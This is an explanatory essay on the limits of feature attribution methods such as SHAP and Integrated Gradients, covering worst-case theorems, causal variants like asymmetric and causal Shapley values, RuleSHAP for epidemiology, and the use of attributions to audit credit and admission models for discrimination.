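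Hiding one feature at a time would have worked better here, giving x1 a score of −1/4 and x2 a score of 0. But that method fails in cases like the missed payment and the bankruptcy. Using (0, 1) as the single reference also helps, giving Shapley values of −1/2 for x1 and 0 for x2, which correctly describe the effect of x1 at this input. That reference differs from the input only in x1, though, so the calculation amounts to changing x1 and looking at the output.

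Létoffé and colleagues show that the problem also occurs beyond a table of four numbers, in a continuous model whose inputs range from 0 to 2. At (1, 1), the output rises steadily with x1 and does not change with x2, yet x1 again scores zero and x2 gets a positive score. With the setting they suggest, the output falls to −7 where x1 is 0 and x2 is 2, which pulls down the average used for comparison.

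### Changing the model somewhere else

An example from Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, isolates this influence of distant cases. Two decision trees predict how many extra-curricular activities a student takes up. Both predict 1 for every honours student and 0 for every other student outside the arts. They differ only for arts students who are not in the honours programme. The scores below are for an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences:

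| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for non-honours arts students, non-urban | 4 | 2 |
| Prediction for non-honours arts students, urban | 7 | 3 |
| **Score of honours status** | **0** | **0.28** |
| **Score of urban household** | **0.08** | **0.03** |
| **Score of field of study** | **−0.50** | **−0.22** |

The trees treat this student identically, and in both, only a change in honours status could alter the prediction. Yet honours status comes first in one ranking and last in the other.

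Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Here honours status alone guarantees it, so the other two features are irrelevant. They then examined every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no inputs. More than 99% of the functions showed at least one kind of mismatch between relevance and the scores, but none showed the complete reversal seen in the first tree, where the relevant feature scores zero and all the irrelevant ones have nonzero scores. These are percentages of functions, each with 16 possible inputs, so they do not measure how often a single explanation would mislead someone. Trained models also do not resemble a random draw from all possible functions.

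### No better than guessing, in the worst case

Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) prove a much more general result, which covers every method that satisfies completeness and a weak form of additivity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

They treat the user as someone running a test. The user has two descriptions of what happens when one feature moves within a small range around its current value, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and must choose between them using only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when that is true. Each is measured on the model where the test does worst. The theorem states that

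$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, and one who always gives the same answer gets 1 for one and 0 for the other. No way of interpreting the attribution scores can guarantee a better combination than these.

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and some of the reference data must lie outside the small range being considered. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this second assumption, but linear models do not.

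The proof is easiest to follow for a model that uses only one feature, such as income. Suppose the model's output for an applicant earning $50,000 is 0.5. The reference data contain two people, earning $20,000 and $80,000, whose outputs are 0.2 and 0.4. Completeness requires income's score to equal the applicant's output minus the average reference output, which is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The outputs at $49,000 and $51,000 do not enter this calculation, so the curve could be rising, falling or flat at $50,000. We could also produce any score without changing the curve around $50,000, by changing the outputs at $20,000 and $80,000. Additivity extends the argument to models with many features, because if only one feature affects the output, it must get the same score as it would in a model with no other features.

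This is a worst-case result. A single pair of awkward models is enough to prove it, and a network trained on real loans might never behave like them. The theorem also does not cover users who have information about their model beyond the scores. It applies to SHAP because SHAP meets both of its requirements. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

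The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, so the theorem does not apply to it. It depends only on the model's behaviour at the input, so it reliably shows whether a small enough change would affect the output. But it can miss the effect of a larger change, for example when the output is saturated.

A Shapley value can give the wrong direction for a model's response even when the model isn't carefully chosen to produce an error. Suppose the model is ax² − x, the input is x = 1, and the reference data have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.75. The slope at that input is positive when a is above 0.5, but the Shapley value is positive only when a is above 4. If a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the two signs disagree 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues derive error rates between 25% and 50% for families of this kind.

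### What happened with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and wine, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. To find the true answers, they made 20 copies of each example in which one feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them. They then asked whether the attribution could predict two things:

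- whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it
- whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did noticeably better than chance on images.

The test of direction treated any raw SHAP score above some threshold as a prediction that raising the feature would help, without considering whether the feature was above or below its average. That rule fails even for the linear loan model above. Dividing each score by the feature's difference from the reference might have produced better predictions, so the poor results do not prove that the scores contained no information about direction. The results still count against reading raw scores this way, as many people do.

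*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves a limit on this problem for smooth models and methods that satisfy completeness, additivity and some further conditions. The scores equal the gradient multiplied by the input's difference from the reference, plus an error whose maximum size depends on how sharply the model curves. For a linear model the error is zero. The worst case therefore requires a model with substantial curvature, and attributions for a nearly linear credit model should be much safer to use for predicting its response to a changed input. The bound also grows with the number of features, so it offers little reassurance about a network that takes thousands of pixels as inputs.

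### The defence that Shapley values answer another question

The simplest defence of SHAP is that its scores were meant to divide up the difference between a prediction and an average. In the two-feature example, the output is 1/4 above the average of 3/4. Knowing only that x2 is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, so it makes sense to give x2 some credit for the difference. The score was not meant to measure whether changing x2 would alter this particular output.

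Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, support part of this defence. They argue that an attribution is a statistic, like a mean or a p-value, and can be used to answer only certain questions. Mean income, for example, is useful even though it doesn't describe the spread of incomes. But they also think that most attribution methods, including SHAP, have no clear link to any question people ask, since the methods are all presented as measures of importance and yet give different results. They list "zero means irrelevant" among the common misinterpretations.

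The defence shows that the arithmetic is sound, but it means the scores can't be used the way many people use them. The critics attack the idea that a score of zero indicates no contribution, which Marques-Silva and Huang trace to the early work on Shapley values for classifiers.

Another defence of SHAP is its record. In a 2025 paper that Létoffé and colleagues quote, He and Shaposhnik acknowledge the reported limitations but point to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity does not establish rigour, and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. These limitations are no reason to reassess a discovery that later experiments confirmed, because the scores only had to suggest a good hypothesis. Reassessment is more reasonable for conclusions that rest on the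 scores alone.

### Corrected SHAP scores

The critics do not want to abandon the Shapley value. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, originally directed their criticism at its use for explanation in general, but the later work blames the value function and replaces it with a logical one:

$$v(T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } T \text{ guarantees the same prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

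In the two-feature example, fixing x1 guarantees an output of 1 and fixing x2 does not, so the corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Honours status likewise gets 1 in both trees, and the other two features get 0. Létoffé and colleagues report a proof that a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant in their sense. The scores also work for predictions that are categories instead of numbers. Changing the outputs for distant cases affects the scores only if it changes which of those outputs match the prediction.

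Corrected scores also have drawbacks. They are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. A single exception anywhere in the input space, however unlikely, changes a guarantee from 1 to 0. A positive score also does not mean that changing the feature would change the prediction. For example, the missed payment and the bankruptcy still get 1/2 each.

Proving a guarantee can also take a lot of computation. It is quick for a decision tree, but a chart in Marques-Silva's July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, lists neural networks among the models for which logic-based explanation was still impractical in 2022. There is no known efficient algorithm for computing the scores exactly in general, so the group's software, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling.

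For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, so it may not hold outside that sample. Using a sample is fast, averaging 49 seconds for an image of a handwritten digit, compared with 281 for SHAP. But when no other row in the sample shares any of an applicant's exact values, each feature alone "guarantees" the prediction and all the scores are equal, as with conditional removal.

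Létoffé and colleagues compared the five features ranked highest by SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. They gave nuSHAP the same samples that SHAP had used. The average score was 0.84 for iris flowers but close to 0 for handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which seems too strong given the result for irises. The two programs also measure different things, so their disagreement does not show which ranking would be more useful to a bank or a doctor.

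### Asking the model directly

Someone who wants to know how the output would change can often change the input and run the model again. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) develops this idea for people refused credit. US lenders must give these applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and many choose the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores.

In one of their examples, a model approves only applicants under 60 with savings of at least 60,000. A quarter of the people in the data meet both conditions, so the average output is 0.25. For an older applicant with lower savings, knowing either fact alone lowers the expected output to 0, so age and savings each get a Shapley value of −0.125. A refusal letter based on these scores would list low savings as a reason, but the model would refuse this applicant whatever their savings.

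The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of permitted changes to it that would lead to approval. Another example from Cheon and colleagues has a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor:

| Feature | Permitted changes | Changes that lead to approval | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 2, 1 or 0 | 2 or 0 | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | Adding one | Adding one | 1 |
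| Age | None | None | 0 |

In a real case from the "Give Me Some Credit" data, none of the four features with the largest SHAP scores could have got the applicant approved, because the applicant could not change them or changing them would not have helped. Changing either of two other features, monthly income or multiple credit lines, could have led to approval.

The method works with any model, but someone has to decide which changes are realistic. The score also does not measure how large a change is needed. If every feature scores zero, either nothing the applicant does will help or the applicant must change several things at once, as with the missed payment and the bankruptcy.

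Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs a direct test needs when there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, and a user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. Trying random values and checking for such a change never gives a false positive, and by their formula five tries detect a real effect more than 90% of the time. Testing ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes about 20,000 runs. Exact Shapley values for ten features and 100 reference rows need roughly 100,000, but the direct test's runs also grow exponentially as features are added. For a whole photograph, a user would first need some idea of which pixels to test. An attribution may provide that, as it did for the watermarked horses.

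When several features may have to change together, a user can search for a counterfactual explanation, the closest permitted input that gives a different prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reviews ways of doing this. The search is easy for linear models, and for collections of decision trees, optimisation software can often prove that no smaller change would work. The search is harder for deep networks, where fast gradient-based searches can propose a much larger change than necessary or find none when one exists. An applicant might then hear that nothing would help when a modest change would have been enough.

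## Can attributions support claims about causes in the world?

Changing an input and rerunning the model shows how the output responds, but not whether the same change would affect the real outcome. The two effects can even go in opposite directions. The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home.

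*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one of the project's models learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. According to the abstract of an AAAS talk about the rule, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, these patients probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and got help faster.

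A negative score for asthma would describe such a model correctly, because changing the asthma column from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk. It might also, in a sense, describe the world correctly, since asthma may have lowered these patients' risk by getting them better care. But the hospitals needed to know who would be safe without that care. If they had used the model to send asthmatic patients home, they would have taken away the treatment that made those patients look safe.

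The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. Scores can help a doctor notice such a pattern, but explaining it takes medical knowledge that isn't in the model.

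### Confounders, mediators and suppressors

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome. Suppose half of a population smokes, and only the smokers have stained fingers, which all of them do. Smokers have a 10% risk of lung cancer and non-smokers 1%. A model whose only input is whether someone has stained fingers predicts 10% for a person who does. The average prediction is 5.5%, so the stains get an attribution of +4.5 percentage points. Scrubbing the person's fingers clean would lower the prediction to 1%, but their risk would still be 10%. Marginal and conditional removal give the same attribution here because there is only one feature.

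*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of bike rentals, where the season affects the temperature, which affects how many people rent a bike. Temperature is a mediator here, meaning a step between a cause and its effect. Suppose a model predicts 100 extra rentals for every degree above the yearly average and ignores the season. For a December day and an October day, both 2 degrees below that average, marginal removal attributes −200 rentals to the temperature and 0 to the season on each day. The zero is correct for the model, but someone who wanted to know why rentals fall in winter would miss that the season affects them through temperature.

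A suppressor helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose one microphone records speech plus background noise, x1 = s + n, and a second records only the noise, x2 = n. The speech s and the noise n are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model f = x1 − x2 recovers the speech perfectly. These are its scores for two recordings that contain speech:

| Recording | Marginal removal: x1, x2 | Conditional removal: x1, x2 |
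|---|---|---|
| Speech and noise (s = 1, n = 1) | 1, −0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| Speech only (s = 1, n = 0) | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The value of x2 alone doesn't show whether anyone is speaking, but marginal removal still gives x2 all the credit in the second recording. Conditional removal helps only in the first recording, where x1 = 2 is already enough to establish that there is speech. When x1 = 1, the sound could be speech or noise, and knowing x2 as well is enough to tell which.

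### Must an important feature be associated with the outcome?

Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and co-authors have argued that suppressors should not count as important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) proposes that a feature should count as important only if it has a genuine statistical dependency with the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same condition and points out that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders. The distinction matters because a model that relies on a confounder may fail when conditions change. An optimal model, by contrast, has to use a suppressor if one is available, as *Feature salience* notes.

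One reply is that the model does use x2. If the second microphone broke and always recorded 0, the output would be wrong whenever there was noise, which is half the time. Janzing and colleagues distinguish real characteristics from model inputs, which supports reading the scores as descriptions of the inputs only.

Both sides seem right about their own question, but the proposed condition is a poor test for causes. Stained fingers would pass it. The two coins from the SAGE example, where the label is 1 when exactly one shows heads, would fail it if we checked them one at a time, even though turning over either coin always changes the label.

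*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) goes further and argues that methods which give scores to suppressors cannot answer any causal questions, including questions about confounding, because finding a confounder first requires recognising which features are associated with the outcome. This is a fair objection to relying on the scores alone, but a user can check for an association directly in the data. The user would still have to work out what causes the association, which is the harder problem.

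### Asymmetric Shapley values change the weights

Several methods try to make Shapley values more causal by adding a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. *Asymmetric Shapley values* uses the graph to decide which orders of the features count:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi)\bigr]$$

Here π is an order of the features and B_π is the set of features that come before i in π. The ordinary Shapley value gives every order the same weight w. The asymmetric version gives zero weight to any order that puts an effect before its known cause, and divides the weight equally among the remaining orders. It drops the symmetry axiom but keeps the other three. The value function v uses conditional removal.

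For the bike model, only the order season, temperature remains. Suppose December days are on average 10 degrees colder than the yearly average and October days 2 degrees warmer. The table compares the resulting scores with those from marginal removal and from causal Shapley values, a method explained below:

| Method | December: season | December: temperature | October: season | October: temperature |
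|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | −1,000 | +800 | +200 | −400 |
| Causal Shapley values | −500 | +300 | +100 | −300 |

The asymmetric scores show that December greatly lowers the prediction, but that this day is warm for December. The October day is cold for the time of year.

The method works without a complete graph. One test, on a network that predicted income from US census records, required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary score but the largest asymmetric one, because it also predicts features such as marital status, occupation and working hours.

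A wrong causal graph can undo these benefits. If someone reversed the arrow and put temperature first, the season would score 0 again. *Asymmetric Shapley values* warns that incorrect causal relationships would "negate the benefits" and tells users to have an expert verify them. Heskes and colleagues also found that adding an arrow can change the scores even when the arrow has no strength. If a model predicts the label in the coin example perfectly, each coin scores 1/4 when the output is 1. Adding an arrow with zero effect from the first coin to the second changes the scores to 0 and 1/2.

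### Causal Shapley values change the value function

Heskes and colleagues keep the equal weights and change what it means to know a feature:

$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T)\bigr]$$

The "do" means that someone sets the features in T from outside instead of just observing them. Setting the season changes the likely temperature, but setting the temperature does not change the season. In the December example, the season adds −1,000 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which gives the average of −500 in the table.

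Heskes and colleagues tested this on a model trained on real rental data from Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. Marginal removal attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to season, and causal values gave credit to both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues consider the last explanation the most natural, but say that user studies should still check how well such explanations meet people's needs.

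The user has to supply at least a partial causal order. If several features share a place in that order, the user must also say whether they depend on each other because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, offers both asymmetric and causal Shapley values but leaves these decisions to the user.

The marginal and conditional removal rules are special cases. Putting all the features in one group with a hidden common cause gives the marginal scores, and assuming that the features all influence one another gives the conditional scores. A user who wants a causal explanation and picks either rule without a causal graph is therefore still making a causal assumption.

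The data may not reveal that the assumption is wrong. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, and ignores obesity. Obesity receives part of the attribution if it causes apnoea or if each makes the other worse, but none if a genetic condition causes both. They constructed these cases to have the same joint distribution of obesity and apnoea, so data on the two features could not show which graph is right. Adding an arrow with no strength to the graph does not distort the attributions here, unlike with asymmetric values.

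### Shapley Flow gives credit to arrows

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that marginal removal and asymmetric Shapley values both reduce a chain of causes to one score per feature. In their example, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, which make the pavement wet, and a model uses the sprinkler and the wetness to predict whether the pavement is slippery. Marginal removal gives the season no credit. Asymmetric values give it all the credit, although turning off the sprinkler would also change the prediction.

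Shapley Flow therefore treats the arrows as the things that receive credit. It starts with the reference values and lets the real values spread through the graph, following one path to the output before starting the next. Each path gets credit for the change in output when its turn comes, averaged over the possible orders. An arrow's score is the sum over all paths p that include it:

$$\phi_e = \sum_{p \ni e} \phi_p$$

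For the December day, with an average day as the reference, the arrow from season to temperature gets a credit of −1,000, the arrow from everything else that affects temperature gets +800, and the arrow from temperature to the model's output gets −200. The credit flowing into each feature equals the credit flowing out, so a reader can see both the immediate cause of the prediction and what led to that cause.

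This requires a complete causal graph and an estimate of how each feature depends on its causes. If the user left out the arrow from season to temperature, season would get nothing and the entire −200 would go to the other influences. Wang and colleagues report zero error for direct and indirect effects in linear models, but they calculated the correct answers from the same graph the method used. The result therefore confirms the arithmetic but not the accuracy of the graph. They call their graph for a health survey an "oversimplification".

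The same survey shows that reading conditional scores causally can mislead. In a model of the risk of death, conditional removal gave age a score of −0.26 for a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old reference person, as if being older were protective. Marginal removal gave +0.1 and asymmetric values gave +0.16. The negative score arose partly because the person's magnesium level suggested someone older than 40, so revealing the real age lowered the predicted risk.

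### From the prediction to the outcome

Better estimates of the relationships among features would not show whether stained fingers cause cancer, because the payout in all three methods is the model's prediction. Setting the fingers to "stained" raises that prediction, so even the causal Shapley value is +4.5 points. Testing whether the stains cause cancer requires including cancer itself in the analysis.

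*Causal SHAP* (2025) does this by estimating each feature's total causal effect on the outcome, using a graph that an algorithm infers from the data. It multiplies the feature's Shapley weights by

$$\gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}$$

where W_i is the estimated effect. A feature with no causal path to the outcome scores zero. That would be the right answer for someone trying to prevent cancer, but it would hide from a developer that the model depends on stained fingers. It also requires the algorithm to get the graph right. Without a column for smoking, an algorithm could easily mistake the stains for a cause.

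Another approach, do-Shapley values, replaces the model's prediction with the expected real outcome after an intervention. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) makes these values easier to compute by training a model of the whole causal system. The method assumes that the user knows the causal graph, and the paper acknowledges that the estimates are sensitive to mistakes in that graph.

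*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tries to make causal explanations of predictions practical for thousands of features. It adapts Integrated Gradients so that each feature gets credit for its direct effect and for its effect through the features it influences. A second model estimates those influences from the causal graph. In a simulation, the method ranked features about as accurately as causal Shapley values and cut the computing time from hours to minutes. The test was favourable because both methods used the true equations linking the features.

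They also applied it to real cells exposed to interferon-β, a protein involved in immune responses. They wanted to find which transcription factors, the proteins that control gene activity, were behind the cells' response. Although the causal graph was only approximate, the method ranked the relevant transcription factors higher than DeepSHAP or ordinary Integrated Gradients did. Such methods are promising in genetics because biologists already know many of the causal links, whereas few people could draw an equally reliable graph for a table of loan applicants.

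### What a scientist can conclude

Scientists often work with observational data, which record what happened without anyone intervening. A Shapley analysis of a model trained on such data can show which features the model uses. With care, it can also reveal associations in the population, including ones that a simple linear analysis would miss, such as an association that appears only above a certain age. These findings are good reasons to run an experiment or collect more data. To claim that changing a feature would change the outcome, scientists need further assumptions about causes, or an intervention.

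Even a claim about associations needs some measure of uncertainty, because another sample of people would give a different model and different scores. Most earlier attempts kept the trained model fixed and measured only the error in calculating its Shapley values. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, address this with RuleSHAP:

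1. Train many decision trees and turn their branches into yes-or-no rules, such as "over 50 and female".
2. Fit a regression that combines these rules with ordinary linear effects, using a Bayesian method that produces many plausible versions of the model instead of one.
3. Compute marginal Shapley values for every version.
4. Report the range that contains 95% of the values for each person and feature, and treat the effect as significant if the range excludes zero.

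They applied it to 10,000 participants in HELIUS, a Dutch health study, and added four columns of random numbers as a check. None of the random columns had a significant effect. The model associated higher blood pressure with age, body mass index and glucose. In the model, women had notably higher cholesterol than men only at older ages, and the gap was largest above 52. This fits other evidence that women's cholesterol rises after menopause.

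Two other results show why significance is not enough for a causal claim. Smoking was associated with lower blood pressure, as in earlier studies. One proposed explanation is a systematic error in measuring smokers' blood pressure. Higher glucose was associated with lower cholesterol, but another study that accounted for diabetes diagnoses and treatment found the opposite. Spadaccini and colleagues suggest that diabetes may be a confounder in their analysis. An ordinary linear model also found both negative associations, so the rules and Shapley values did not create them.

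RC Trust's *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*, a September 2026 news item about a keynote by Fokkema, presents RuleSHAP as a way to use Shapley values for "scientific inference". That description is fair if the inference concerns associations. Spadaccini and colleagues state that the results have no causal interpretation without further modifications. They also note that people with diabetes may have been less willing to join the study, which could have created some of the patterns.

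The method is slow. On a computing cluster, it took about six hours for 1,000 people and nearly five days for 5,000, although the researchers used more samples than most analyses would need. Faster software would allow larger studies and narrower ranges, but it would not remove the confounding. If diabetes treatment lowers cholesterol, a larger study that didn't record treatment would only estimate the same misleading association more precisely. To find out whether lowering glucose changes cholesterol, researchers would have to measure treatment and any other common causes, or run a trial.

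## Can attributions show that a model discriminates?

In 2019, women appeared to get lower credit limits on the Apple Card than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an explicit input. *Explainability in machine learning*, a blog post by Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England, gives this as an example of an outcome that attribution methods struggle to explain.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

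Unequal treatment, or disparate treatment in US law, means a decision depends on a person's group. Some researchers count only direct use of the protected attribute, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* also counts indirect use through proxies. Unequal outcomes, or disparate impact, means the results differ between groups, whatever rule produced them.

One common measure of unequal outcomes is the difference in approval rates:

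$$P(\text{approved} \mid A) - P(\text{approved} \mid B)$$

A model satisfies demographic parity if this difference is zero. Some auditors use the ratio of the two rates instead. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes the 80% rule, a US employment guideline under which no group's acceptance rate should be below 80% of the highest group's rate.

The other common measure compares errors. For a lender, the most important one may be refusing people who would have repaid:

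$$P(\text{refused} \mid \text{would repay}, A) - P(\text{refused} \mid \text{would repay}, B)$$

The two measures can give different results. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, and a perfect model approves exactly those people. It makes no errors in either group, but the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. To equalize the rates, the model would have to approve some people who would default or refuse some who would repay.

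Equal error rates can also hide an injustice. Kusner and Loftus point out that disabled people find it harder to repay a loan when employers discriminate against them. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would have equal error rates and still pass on the effects of that discrimination.

### A zero score does not clear a model

Suppose a model approves everyone in the North district and refuses everyone else. Groups A and B are the same size, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B live in the North. The model has a column for group membership but ignores it. With marginal removal, these are the results:

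| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 20% |
| Score of group membership, every applicant | 0 | 0 |
| Score of district, average | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The zeros are correct, because changing the group column never changes a decision. But someone who checked only that column would conclude that the model was neutral, despite a 60-point gap.

Conditional removal gives group membership a score of +0.15 for everyone in group A and −0.15 for everyone in group B, because knowing the group helps predict the district. These scores are a useful warning, but they disappear if the lender deletes the group column.

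Whether the district rule is fair depends on facts missing from the table. If everyone in the North repays and nobody else does, the model makes no errors. If people in both districts are equally likely to repay, the attributions are the same, but the model wrongly refuses 20% of the good borrowers in group A and 80% of those in group B.

### A non-zero score can come from a fairer model

Now suppose a college wants to admit everyone whose true ability is at least 60. In both groups, a third of the applicants have an ability of 55, a third 65 and a third 75. The admission test is accurate for group A but reads 10 points low for group B. One model uses the test alone, and another adds 10 points for members of group B:

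| | Test alone | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Group A admitted | 67% | 67% |
| Group B admitted | 33% | 67% |
| Qualified members of group B refused | 50% | 0% |
| Score of group membership, A and B | 0, 0 | −5, +5 |

The scores in the last row explain the number of points that the model compares with 60. An auditor who treated any use of group membership as a fault would reject the corrected model and accept the one that refuses half of group B's qualified applicants.

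The corrected model formally treats the groups differently, which may be illegal even when it makes the outcomes fairer. A non-zero score under marginal removal is reasonable evidence that the model uses the column, but it doesn't show whether this use harms anyone.

### Splitting a gap among the features

Attributions become more useful once someone has measured a gap. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, use Shapley values to divide the gap among the features. For demographic parity, their method amounts to subtracting a feature's average score in one group from its average score in the other:

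$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid B]$$

These differences add up to the gap in the model's average output, by completeness. In the district example, the district gets 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6 and group membership gets 0, which correctly identifies the district as the proxy.

Begley and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted high incomes from US census records. The gap between men and women was 0.193. They then removed the model's dependence on the sex column, much as Frye and colleagues did with similar data. Sex's share of the gap fell to zero, but the gap itself fell only to 0.184. The new model used marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household) as proxies for sex, so their shares of the gap increased.

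They also trained a correction that made the model satisfy demographic parity. In the corrected model, the effects of sex and relationship almost exactly cancelled those of marital status and the other features. Like the corrected test, the corrected model had more equal outcomes because it used a protected attribute. Across five methods of reducing the gap in the census data, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

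Begley and colleagues argue that their method prevents a developer from hiding unfairness, because the shares must still add up to the whole gap. That is true, but anyone can calculate the gap from the model's outputs without Shapley values. The shares are useful for deciding which columns to investigate, although which of two correlated proxies ranks higher may depend on the random seed used in training.

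Dividing the gap by feature also ignores how the features affect each other. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes an alternative that divides the gap among causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome. For example, sex might affect a predicted income through working hours or occupation, and a lender might consider only one of those paths acceptable. As with Shapley Flow, someone has to supply or estimate the causal relationships.

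### Where the split can mislead

A tutorial in the SHAP software's documentation, SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, tests the same kind of split on 10,000 simulated borrowers. True default risk is unrelated to sex, so any gap between men and women must be an error. The tutorial then introduces different faults:

| Fault in the data | Gap in predicted risk | What the split shows |
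|---|---|---|
| Women's income is under-reported | Yes | Reported income |
| Women's defaults are under-reported | None | Nothing |
| The same, with a feature correlated with sex | Yes | The correlated feature |
| The same, with women's job history also under-reported | None | Two effects that cancel |

The first result is less of a success than it looks because, according to the tutorial, the split would be the same if women really did earn less. The lender could fix a reporting error by correcting the income column, but would face a harder decision about how to treat a real difference in income.

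The second result is more worrying. The training labels recorded defaults for about 30% of women instead of 40%, but none of the features was related to sex, so the model could not learn the difference. Neither the outcomes nor the scores showed the bias in the labels. When the tutorial added a score for purchases of "Brand X", which was correlated with sex, the model used it to reproduce the bias. The split then pointed to the Brand X score, although that column contained no error.

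The tutorial adds sex to the model to distinguish faulty labels from faulty features. The share of the gap assigned to the Brand X score moves to sex, while the share assigned to job history doesn't change. This works in the simulation because men and women have the same true risk. In real data, a true difference in risk might also shift attribution to sex, so the test could not prove that the labels were wrong.

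The cancelling effects also matter because, in the last row of the table, women who have not shopped at Brand X get worse credit scores than they should, even though women as a whole do not. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) likewise notes that, for classifiers in general, equal outcomes do not imply that each feature contributes equally in every group.

Average scores can also hide a difference in decisions. Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.5, while half of group B gets 0.3 and the other half gets 0.7. Both groups average 0.5, but a lender that approves scores above 0.6 would approve nobody in group A and half of group B. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that comparing groups' average SHAP values is neither sufficient nor necessary to establish demographic parity. An auditor who cares about approvals should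 therefore divide the gap in approval rates among the features, instead of the gap in average scores.

### Predicting the group from the explanations

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes a different use of Shapley values. A second classifier, the Equal Treatment Inspector, learns to predict a person's group from the Shapley values for the model's decision about that person. If its predictions are better than chance, the thesis concludes that the model treats the groups differently.

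In the district example, the inspector could predict "A" whenever the district's score is positive and "B" whenever it is negative, and be right 80% of the time. This would reveal the problem that the zero score for group membership hid. The inspector can also detect effects that cancel in the final prediction, because it takes each feature's score as a separate input.

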